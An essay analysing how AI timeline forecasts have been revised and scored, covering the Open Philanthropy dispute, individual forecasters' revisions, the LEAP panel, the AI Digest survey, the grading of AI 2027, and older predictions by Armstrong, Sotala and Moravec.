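In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (20 December 2025), Yudkowsky extended the social explanation from one researcher to her employer and to effective altruists in Oxford. He believed that both groups had held bad views about timelines and risk, and that those views had controlled funding. He asked for evidence that anyone with a median of less than 30 years or a risk estimate above 10% had real power over grants or publicity before ChatGPT. He would not accept evidence that people could disagree in meetings or on forums.

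He thought Open Philanthropy's staff were sincere but had reached their conclusions by following "the weighted average of facial expressions on people you care about". He gave them no credit for shortening their timelines after ChatGPT came out, because he thought they were still following those expressions, which ChatGPT had changed.

The best evidence against Yudkowsky came from a 2017 exercise with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. Someone who had run it reported the results in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. Eight people had drawn their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, only 17 years away at the time, so Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong about this group.

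The evidence about Open Philanthropy is mixed. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* said that most of its AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with earlier AI and greater danger than Yudkowsky's thresholds. But the commenter also explained that many staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. A funder with a median forecast of 2050 could reasonably make the same grants, so the grants don't show what the staff believed.

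Another reply concerned a report by Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up its own development and got earlier dates. Someone who had helped build the model wrote that its basic argument was already in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that the report was close to final before ChatGPT's release. Davidson therefore didn't need ChatGPT to change his mind, though he could appear to have followed the prevailing mood because Open Philanthropy published the report two months after ChatGPT came out. The early spreadsheet doesn't show that his conclusions influenced grants in 2021.

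Staff also disagreed with one another. Cotra had warned in 2020 that her conclusions did not yet reflect an "institutional view", and lukeprog, an Open Philanthropy staff member, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that no single institutional view existed. Yudkowsky had anticipated this answer by asking whose view controlled the money. He also said that all the prizes in Open Philanthropy's contest inviting people to change its mind went to arguments for later AI or less danger.

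Whether 2050 was a bad forecast is still disputed. One participant noted that Cotra had been predicting a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, and said their own median for that was still around 2045. Others pointed out that outsiders had expected much slower progress than she had. In 2020 she predicted that somebody would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. Two years later, superforecasters expected the largest run of 2030 to cost $100 million. So if Cotra was adjusting her forecasts towards respectable opinion, they were still far from it.

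### Why the causes are hard to separate

Suppose two forecasters both expect AGI in 2040. A new model comes out, and during the next month most of the field moves its dates four years earlier. One forecaster studies the model's results and moves to 2036. The other reads only her friends' posts and also moves to 2036. Their forecast logs are identical, and both could truthfully say that the new model changed their mind.

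To tell new evidence from social pressure, we would need a case where the evidence supported one revision and the forecaster's friends favored another. Such cases are rare, because forecasters talk to each other most when there is news. Even then, a forecaster may revise for another reason. Joe Carlsmith describes how a danger can feel more real when it is in front of you, even if it is exactly what you had predicted. Someone who revises a forecast because a new model felt frightening may have learned nothing new and may not be copying anyone.

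The fact that a revision came after a conversation is only weak evidence of social pressure, because a friend can pass on a measurement, point out a mistake or explain an argument, and all of these are good reasons to revise. Cotra's main argument in 2022 came partly from conversations, but she wrote it down, so a reader who has never met Shulman or Christiano can judge it. If a forecaster would have revised less after finding the same argument in an anonymous note, some of the revision was deference.

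### Signs that help, and how they fail

When a forecaster names the input that changed and gives its old and new values, readers can test the explanation by putting the old value back and seeing whether the old date returns. We used this test to estimate that about a third of Kokotajlo's April 2026 revision came from his impression of one model. But a forecaster with a complicated model can always find some input to attribute a revision to. Cotra named several changed inputs in 2022, and Ngo used her list as evidence that she could have chosen differently earlier.

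Timing can help too. A forecast that changes just after a measurement comes out, or before the mood changes, is more likely to be responding to evidence. Davidson's spreadsheet is the clearest example. But people hear most from their friends just after a release, and they often publish a change of mind long after it happened. Greenblatt's update appeared shortly after GPT-5, although most of the change dated from earlier in the year.

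A forecaster's stated reason for a revision is much more convincing if they wrote down a threshold in advance, such as "if the time horizon passes 20 hours by June, I'll move my median two years earlier", because they can't have invented it afterwards. Suppose that 30% of revisions driven by evidence follow such a threshold, and only 5% of revisions driven by social pressure do so by luck. Finding one would then give a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of evidence. A reason given afterwards might appear in 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, for a ratio of only 1.3. These percentages are invented, but the difference between the ratios is probably realistic. However, a noisy measurement can cross a threshold by accident, and few forecasters publish thresholds.

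Forecasters who respond to evidence should be ready to move either way. Cotra's 2022 post at least listed reasons for longer timelines as well as shorter ones. But one person's revisions are too few for the statistical tests to reveal much, and real news can point in one direction for years. Moving both ways doesn't rule out social pressure either. Most of the forecasters on FutureSearch's chart lengthened their timelines in 2025 and shortened them in 2026, so someone who only copied them would have moved both ways too.

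Somebody who gives one date in public and another in private may be hiding an unpopular opinion, but they may also have a better reason. A participant in the Open Philanthropy dispute described a confidential 2018 talk in which two people close to the organisation took short timelines seriously. They wanted secrecy because they feared that others would hear only that AI was important and start building it without taking the danger seriously. Matching dates don't rule out social pressure either, because people can sincerely absorb their friends' views. The Zurich students moved towards one another's guesses even though they sat in separate cubicles and had nothing to gain by conforming. If Yudkowsky is right about Open Philanthropy, its staff would have given the same dates in private as in public.

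An opinion that somebody adopted to fit in should weaken once they leave the group or the group changes its mind, but in practice new evidence arrives in the meantime. ChatGPT changed both what people could comfortably say and what they knew about AI, so a forecast that changed after its release could reflect new evidence or a change in social pressure. If a forecast didn't change, the forecaster may just dislike admitting mistakes.

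### Three revisions compared

The table applies these signs to Lifland's move from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, Kokotajlo's from 2028 to the end of 2029 in August 2025, and Cotra's revision of her short-term forecasts in March 2026.

| Sign | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named fact or input | None that he remembers | Greenblatt's written argument | Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon |
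| Timing | No data release mentioned | The day after a conversation, in the month of GPT-5 | Soon after the measurement |
| Threshold stated in advance | None | None | A published range |
| Moves both ways | Yes | Yes | Her main revisions have all been earlier |
| Private and public estimates | No separate private record | Published the next day | Explained openly, including her doubts |
| Persistence | Moved earlier again, then back to 2035 | Lasted until new evidence in April 2026 | The pressure for short timelines only grew |

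Lifland's revision looks the most socially influenced, mainly because he admits the influence. The only reason he could give the AI Futures Project's readers was that he had spent time around people with shorter timelines, whose opinions he had deliberately discounted three years earlier. Their names aren't in the log, but Kokotajlo is an obvious candidate, since his median was 2027 and work on the first draft of *AI 2027* had started that January. If Kokotajlo was the only influence, Lifland closed about 27% of the gap between their medians (3 of 11 years).

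Those people may well have given him good arguments, but nobody can check that now. By November 2025 Lifland had returned to 2035 after building two models. This doesn't show that his original move was justified, because he reached the date in a different way and chose many of the models' inputs himself. His candour also makes comparisons unfair, because a forecaster who moved for the same reason without saying so would look better in the table.

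Kokotajlo's revision followed a conversation even more closely, but readers have much better evidence for judging it. He pointed them to Greenblatt's post at Redwood Research, so anyone could check whether AI had progressed as slowly as Greenblatt claimed. He also kept his own view on two important questions, including how likely the time horizon was to start growing much faster, which he would have had less reason to do if he only wanted to agree with a friend.

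The argument would be stronger if either of them had set a threshold beforehand. Besides the eight-hour time horizon, Greenblatt's markers of very fast progress were near-perfect scores on a well-known programming benchmark and 75–80% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. But he gave these figures in the same post that reported the disappointment. He had earlier published his case for expecting fast progress, which helps, but he still had some freedom to decide afterwards what would have counted.

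Kokotajlo's later date lasted for about eight months, and he moved it slightly later still before reversing in April 2026. His reasons for reversing included new measurements. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported slightly shorter timelines again. This pattern could reflect a response to evidence or, because many other forecasters reversed at the same time, following the crowd. The written argument is the main reason to prefer the first explanation.

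Cotra's revision is the easiest to defend. On 14 January 2026, while working at METR, she had published forecasts for the end of the year. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

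Going from 5 hours to 12 takes about 1.3 doublings, so the horizon had doubled roughly every two months. Her new guess requires another three doublings in about ten months, which is a slower pace. Even so, if her January forecast was a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it gave 100 hours only about a 1% chance. She had good evidence for revising her forecast, but she had also been too confident in January.

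A single measurement would not have justified such a large change. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which barely excluded the possibility of no improvement. Cotra also relied on other evidence. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes completed 14 of the 19 METR software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, though the results were imperfect. She warned that METR might not be able to build tasks hard enough to measure the horizon by December, in which case nobody will be able to score her new guess properly.

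Hers is also the only one of the three cases in which the evidence and the views of some of her colleagues pointed in opposite directions. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Several other forecasters, including some who generally expect AI sooner than she does, told her this seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6, she wrote that 10% felt about right again.

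The word "again" suggests that their comments had made her doubt the number. If she had still believed 10% when the new results came in, they should have raised her estimate. If the results were twice as likely in a world where full automation was coming that year, they would have raised it to about 18%. She ended up back at 10%, perhaps because her colleagues' comments had lowered her private estimate before the results raised it again. Her published figure was 10% both times, so a log of her forecasts would show no revision.

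## How forecasts of recent AI progress have scored

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 come due on 31 December, but anyone can already check her forecasts for 2025 and many that superforecasters, AI researchers and members of the public have made since 2022. People who forecast several years ahead mostly underestimated the pace of progress. A large group that forecast only one year ahead got most benchmarks about right. Some forecasts, including the scenario in *AI 2027*, overestimated the pace.

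### The tournament of 2022

The 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament debated long-term risks and also answered questions about the near future. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group of participants had assigned to four AI outcomes that later happened.

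| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but even they gave three of the outcomes no more than a one in four chance.

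According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. They overestimated progress in some technologies other than AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

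Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly, which suit such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than extending the trend.

### What AI researchers expected

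Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, that date was 2060. The 2023 respondents also gave 2116 as the date when all occupations could be fully automated. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring (being drawn towards a number one has just seen).

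Those dates are too far off to score, but one answer from the next survey may already be wrong. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports answers from December 2024. The median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians haven't formally validated it and may need several years to do so. If the solution holds up, the median was about 28 years too late.

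Other forecasters came closer, but few were accurate. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as fantasy.

AI Impacts published these results in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered. The results therefore reflect what researchers thought before most of the reasoning models that changed the field came out, rather than their opinion at the time of publication.

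### LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has put new questions to its members every month or so since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, 20 of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. FRI also recruited 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

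Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what had happened. He scored his own forecasts and chose which questions to show. The expert and public medians below come from FRI's reports, and the other forecasts come from Todd.

| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2030 | Median expert | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
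| FrontierMath, 2030 | Median member of the public | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Median expert | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | Median expert | 33% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
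| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming. At the time of the survey, the best single model had solved one problem in its hard section, and the median expert expected AI to solve about two by the end of 2026. Within weeks, GPT-5.2 had solved five, when the section had only 15 problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the four leading models had already solved three different problems between them, so the jump was smaller than it looked. Todd gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%, not the 33% that five out of 15 implies. The forecast was too low on either figure,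 and the two may differ because the set of problems changes over time.

Half of all outcomes should exceed a forecaster's median, so a median that turns out too low isn't necessarily a bad forecast. Todd reports that three of his five formal forecasts fell inside his stated range. If his ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as the panel usually requests, a calibrated forecaster would expect two or three out of five. His results are consistent with good calibration, but five questions are too few to establish it, and in both misses progress was faster than he had forecast.

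Todd blames two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also thought about benchmark scores in the wrong units. Going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like going from 10% to 12%.

The choice of units makes a big difference when extrapolating FrontierMath scores. Converting scores to odds is convenient because odds can keep doubling without the score passing 100%. The best score rose from about 2% in late November 2024 to 40% at the end of 2025, so the odds rose from 0.02 to 0.67, or five doublings in 13 months. Another year at that rate would bring the odds to about 16.6, or a score of 94%. AI reached that score about three months sooner than this extrapolation implied.

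This was much harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and claimed a score of 24% on FrontierMath. Anyone who measured the trend from that score would have seen the odds only about double during 2025, and another doubling gives roughly 60% for the end of 2026. The same arithmetic supports either forecast, depending on whether o3 was part of the trend or an exceptional jump. Both would still have been much closer than Todd's 32%.

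The panel's forecast of AI use at work looks too low, but this may be because FRI gave the forecasters a low starting figure. Most of them expected people to use AI for 4% of their work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual share as 5.7%. FRI had told them that the share in late 2024 was 2%, but the economists behind that figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%. Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the same series, the share grew by about 40%, less than the doubling the panel had expected.

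LEAP's most quoted question is harder to use. Panellists chose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030, and the average expert gave 23% to the rapid one and 28% to the slow one. However, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had asked what the panel would say in 2030 rather than what would happen, and it revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* includes a further objection, that even the slow scenario had household robots arriving earlier than an optimistic Wall Street analyst expected. Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had no option to choose.

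Extending a trend worked well for forecasting when AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) benchmark that compares their forecasts. FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. By July 2026, AI had probably done so, according to FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters were more bullish than experts about AI beating them, with a median forecast of 2028. That forecast is still open because matching them isn't the same as beating them. Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that FRI's summary left out much of what they had said.

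### A year when forecasters were about right

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey with the AI Futures Project in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, as Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, explain. The results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

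| Measure at the end of 2025 | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
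| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The survey's forecasts were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but they underestimated progress on Cybench and OSWorld and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified. The FrontierMath result is weaker evidence of forecasting skill because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and anyone who answered afterwards already knew about the jump to 24%.

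The miss on SWE-bench Verified might also reflect faults in the benchmark. A commenter at the AI Futures Project noted that OpenAI has since rejected it as a measure of leading models because some of its tests are flawed and models had seen solutions during training. Flawed tests could lower scores and leaked solutions could raise them, so the true score is unclear.

The largest error was in the revenue forecasts, partly because the starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. The correct starting total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple within the year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from that starting point, but it grew almost fivefold.

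The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the ratings and raised its ratings in the other three areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These give an average Brier score of (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49)/3 ≈ 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

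Cotra came third out of 421 forecasters. In her review at Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before o3 was announced. She had also underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion, little more than half the true figure. She noted that people are usually said to make the opposite mistake, underestimating how well models will do on tests and overestimating how useful they will be.

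These 421 people were mostly readers of the AI Digest who followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. That helps explain why they did better than LEAP's experts. But within the group, people with longer timelines were very slightly more accurate than people with shorter ones. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is decades away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. The economist Ege Erdil is one example.

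Metaculus provides little evidence on these questions. Its question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters, and the answer was no. The latest estimate on *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* was 42.4%, less than two points from Epoch AI's figure. But only 22 people took part, and anyone forecasting late in the year would have had most of its results available. Two questions about one benchmark can't establish a track record, and the site's well-known questions about AGI are still open.

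### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project scores its scenario by comparing the speed of real events with the speed of events in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, call this ratio the pace of progress. A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are taking twice as long. For example, the leading company's valuation in the scenario reaches $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April and $500 billion in October. That growth took about six months instead of the scenario's two, so the pace was roughly a third.

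Averaged over the different kinds of prediction, progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion compared with a predicted $18 billion. The best SWE-bench Verified score was far behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 compared with a predicted 85%. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast run of the April 2025 model, and at 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve on the forecast's graph.

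The uplift forecast scored badly because the authors wrote the scenario before METR published its experiment in which AI slowed programmers down, and so assumed too much uplift at the start. In the comments at the AI Futures Project, they said their estimate of uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally believed it was at the beginning of the year. They thought the grade was arguably too harsh, because AI had become more helpful during the year.

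In the scenario, AI is about to take over coding at the beginning of 2027, around 21 months after publication. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's speed, reaching that point would take 21/0.65 ≈ 32 months, until December 2027, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that growth in computing power and staff would slow down, which moved the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

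By August 2026 the project had raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%. Some of the increase came from new data, and actual revenue was well ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the authors had also dropped some older predictions on which the scenario had done poorly, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The estimate also depends on the averaging method. In February, counting every prediction separately instead of averaging by category gave a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The change from 65% to 70–90% is therefore weak evidence that AI sped up in 2026.

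A pace below 1 can still be faster than the authors themselves expected. In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the scenario has one in March 2027. If his median were exactly right and progress were steady, the world would move at about 37% of the scenario's speed (23 months divided by 62). By this rough measure, a pace of 65% was much faster than he expected. The comparison overstates his error, because he expected progress to slow later and so would have predicted a pace above 37% for the first year.

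The scenario's clearest misses were outside the laboratories. The forecasters said their biggest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. The poll they used showed no increase, though they suspected that a better question would have found one. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the research of the country's AI companies in mid-2026 and gives them priority for computing power, but nothing like this seems to have happened. The forecasters were more accurate about how far behind the Chinese companies would be, predicting about six months when one index suggested about four.

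The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on schedule, but readers found some of these judgments too generous. One asked how predictions about Agent-1, the scenario's first model built to help with AI research, could be mostly right when no real model had the time horizon shown for Agent-1 on the project's graph. Another objected that OpenAI and Anthropic had only taken precautions against biological weapons in case their models were dangerous, without finding that they were. Predictions of numbers, such as a valuation, are harder to dispute in this way.

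### Forecasts that held

In March 2025, Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably continue "pretty much as normal for a while". He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he says there have been none. Murphy and colleagues cite several 2025 analyses that found small effects on total employment, along with some evidence of less entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI.

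Many people with short timelines made the same prediction, so its success isn't evidence in favour of long timelines. It does count against anyone who expected mass unemployment by 2026.

Todd's other success was his prediction that four sources of progress would all keep working through 2028: larger training runs, reinforcement learning, longer thinking time and software that lets models act as agents. All four have worked so far, with two years left in the forecast. He may have overestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow, as he expected it to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

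### How much a run of misses proves

A forecast of AI progress by 2030 can be proven wrong early only if progress is faster than predicted. LEAP's experts were wrong about FrontierMath as soon as AI passed 75%, four years before the deadline, but if progress had stalled at 45%, their forecast would still be open. Any list of scores compiled before the deadlines will therefore overrepresent forecasts that underestimated progress. Todd's list has this problem because it includes several forecasts for the end of 2026 and later. The AI Digest survey doesn't, because all its questions resolved on one day. Its results were more mixed, but that difference also reflects who took part.

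The misses also share a cause. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the four AI outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the outcomes were independent. But MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad all depended on how quickly language models improved, so someone who underestimated that pace would have missed all four. The true ratio may be closer to the 2 to 4 that a single question gives. For the same reason, a forecaster who was right about a dozen benchmarks in 2026 may have made only one good guess.

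Once models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, it also no longer shows how wrong forecasts were. FrontierMath was at 94% in September 2026, so even a model twice as capable could add only a few points. Todd's forecast of 97% for 2030 now looks more than three years too late, but the test can't show whether progress sped up again in the autumn.

Past errors are a poor guide to current accuracy if forecasters have learned from them. Todd says that he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate, though this is his own assessment over less than a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that LEAP's members also changed their forecasts, raising their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040 between mid-2025 and May 2026. Anyone who now moves the panel's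 dates earlier because its past forecasts were too slow may be repeating a correction that its members have already made.

None of these results measures the accuracy of an AGI forecast. People who forecast related questions well may not forecast AGI well, as accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. Participants also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour. If he doesn't, it will be only 0.99/0.91 ≈ 1.1 in the superforecasters' favour, which would be little evidence of which group forecast better.

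## How older forecasts of technology turned out

Most of LEAP's forecasts for 2030 have not yet resolved, but many older technology forecasts, made ten to thirty years ahead, have already come due. The forecasters mostly expected too much, except in computing, where several bold forecasts came true and some cautious ones proved far too low. These older records are harder to interpret than LEAP's because hardly any of the forecasters gave probabilities, and a score can depend on how generously someone reads an ambiguous sentence.

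### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected 257 predictions about AI dating back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, reduced each of the 95 to a single year to compare them. If somebody gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint, and if somebody gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. Some people had predicted slightly weaker AI and others superintelligence, but he didn't adjust their dates because the collection contained about as many of each.

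The 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala examined often differed by fifty years, and seven were for dates after 2100. But 34 of them put AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. People had joked for years that predictors like dates about 20 years off because they are close enough to make the predictor's work look important, but too far away for anyone to prove the predictor wrong before retirement. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster weak evidence that experts do prefer such dates.

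They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that AI experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and 12 of those (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. About 17% would have done so if the predictions had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after that date, so the law has little support. The test doesn't settle the looser claim that people expect to see AI in their lifetimes. A 30-year-old who predicts AI in 20 years expects to see it, but her prediction counts against the law because she should live for several decades after that.

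The paper's most famous finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, rested on a spreadsheet error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the published data didn't identify the experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had reached their date. That column marked 62 predictions as relying on "expert authority", meaning an expert's opinion without further reasons, and the paper had compared exactly 62 experts with 33 non-experts. Experts who explained their reasoning therefore counted as non-experts. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

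Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives his results.

| Predictor | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictors | 36% | 22% |

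The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect AI in 10 to 25 years. They may have known more, but people who think AGI is close also have more reason to work on it. The same applies to the staff of today's AI companies.

People who publish predictions can also differ from colleagues who don't. Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, and his results suggest that most thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. They were right, while the best-known public predictions from before 1980 were too early. Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions seems to count the whole survey as one prediction, so it can't show this difference.

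By 2012, the dates of 15 predictions had passed without human-level AI. Most were made before the "AI winter" of the eighties and nineties, when enthusiasm for the field collapsed. Like newer predictions, they had clustered around 20 years ahead, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that the newer ones suffered from the same biases. They may be right, but until human-level AI arrives, every prediction that has come due will have failed. The popular prediction of about 20 years may turn out to be correct. Someone who said "16 to 25 years" in 2012 was predicting 2028 to 2037, which covers many of the dates that forecasters give now, after far more work.

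### How Hans Moravec's dates moved

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, is a useful early case because he wrote down why his dates changed. The 2010 date in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and the 2040 date he had given by 1999 are for different things. Some readers take both as dates for human-level AI and conclude that his forecast moved back thirty years in eleven. The newspapers made the same mistake with Kokotajlo.

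The 2010 date was for hardware. Moravec wrote that if progress continued, a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power for humanlike intelligence before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) takes the book's heading about human equivalence in 40 years as a prediction of human-level AI in 2028. The 2040 date was for a robot that could move around freely and had a human's intellectual abilities. Moravec gave that date in 1999, but an archive at Elon University has him giving the same year to *Wired* in 1995. The delay from 2028 to 2040 is 12 years, but the 2040 milestone is also somewhat harder.

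Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes the earlier changes. All these dates are for computing power.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second to match a brain | When he expected that much power |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | In about 20 years, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made |
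| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | By 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | By about 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

The first two forecasts were conditional, and he gave them up when it became clear that nobody would pay for the effort. After that, he mainly revised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. Raising that estimate a hundredfold adds 6.6 doublings, or ten years if computing power doubles every 18 months. His last date hardly moved despite the higher estimate, because the price of computing had been falling faster than before.

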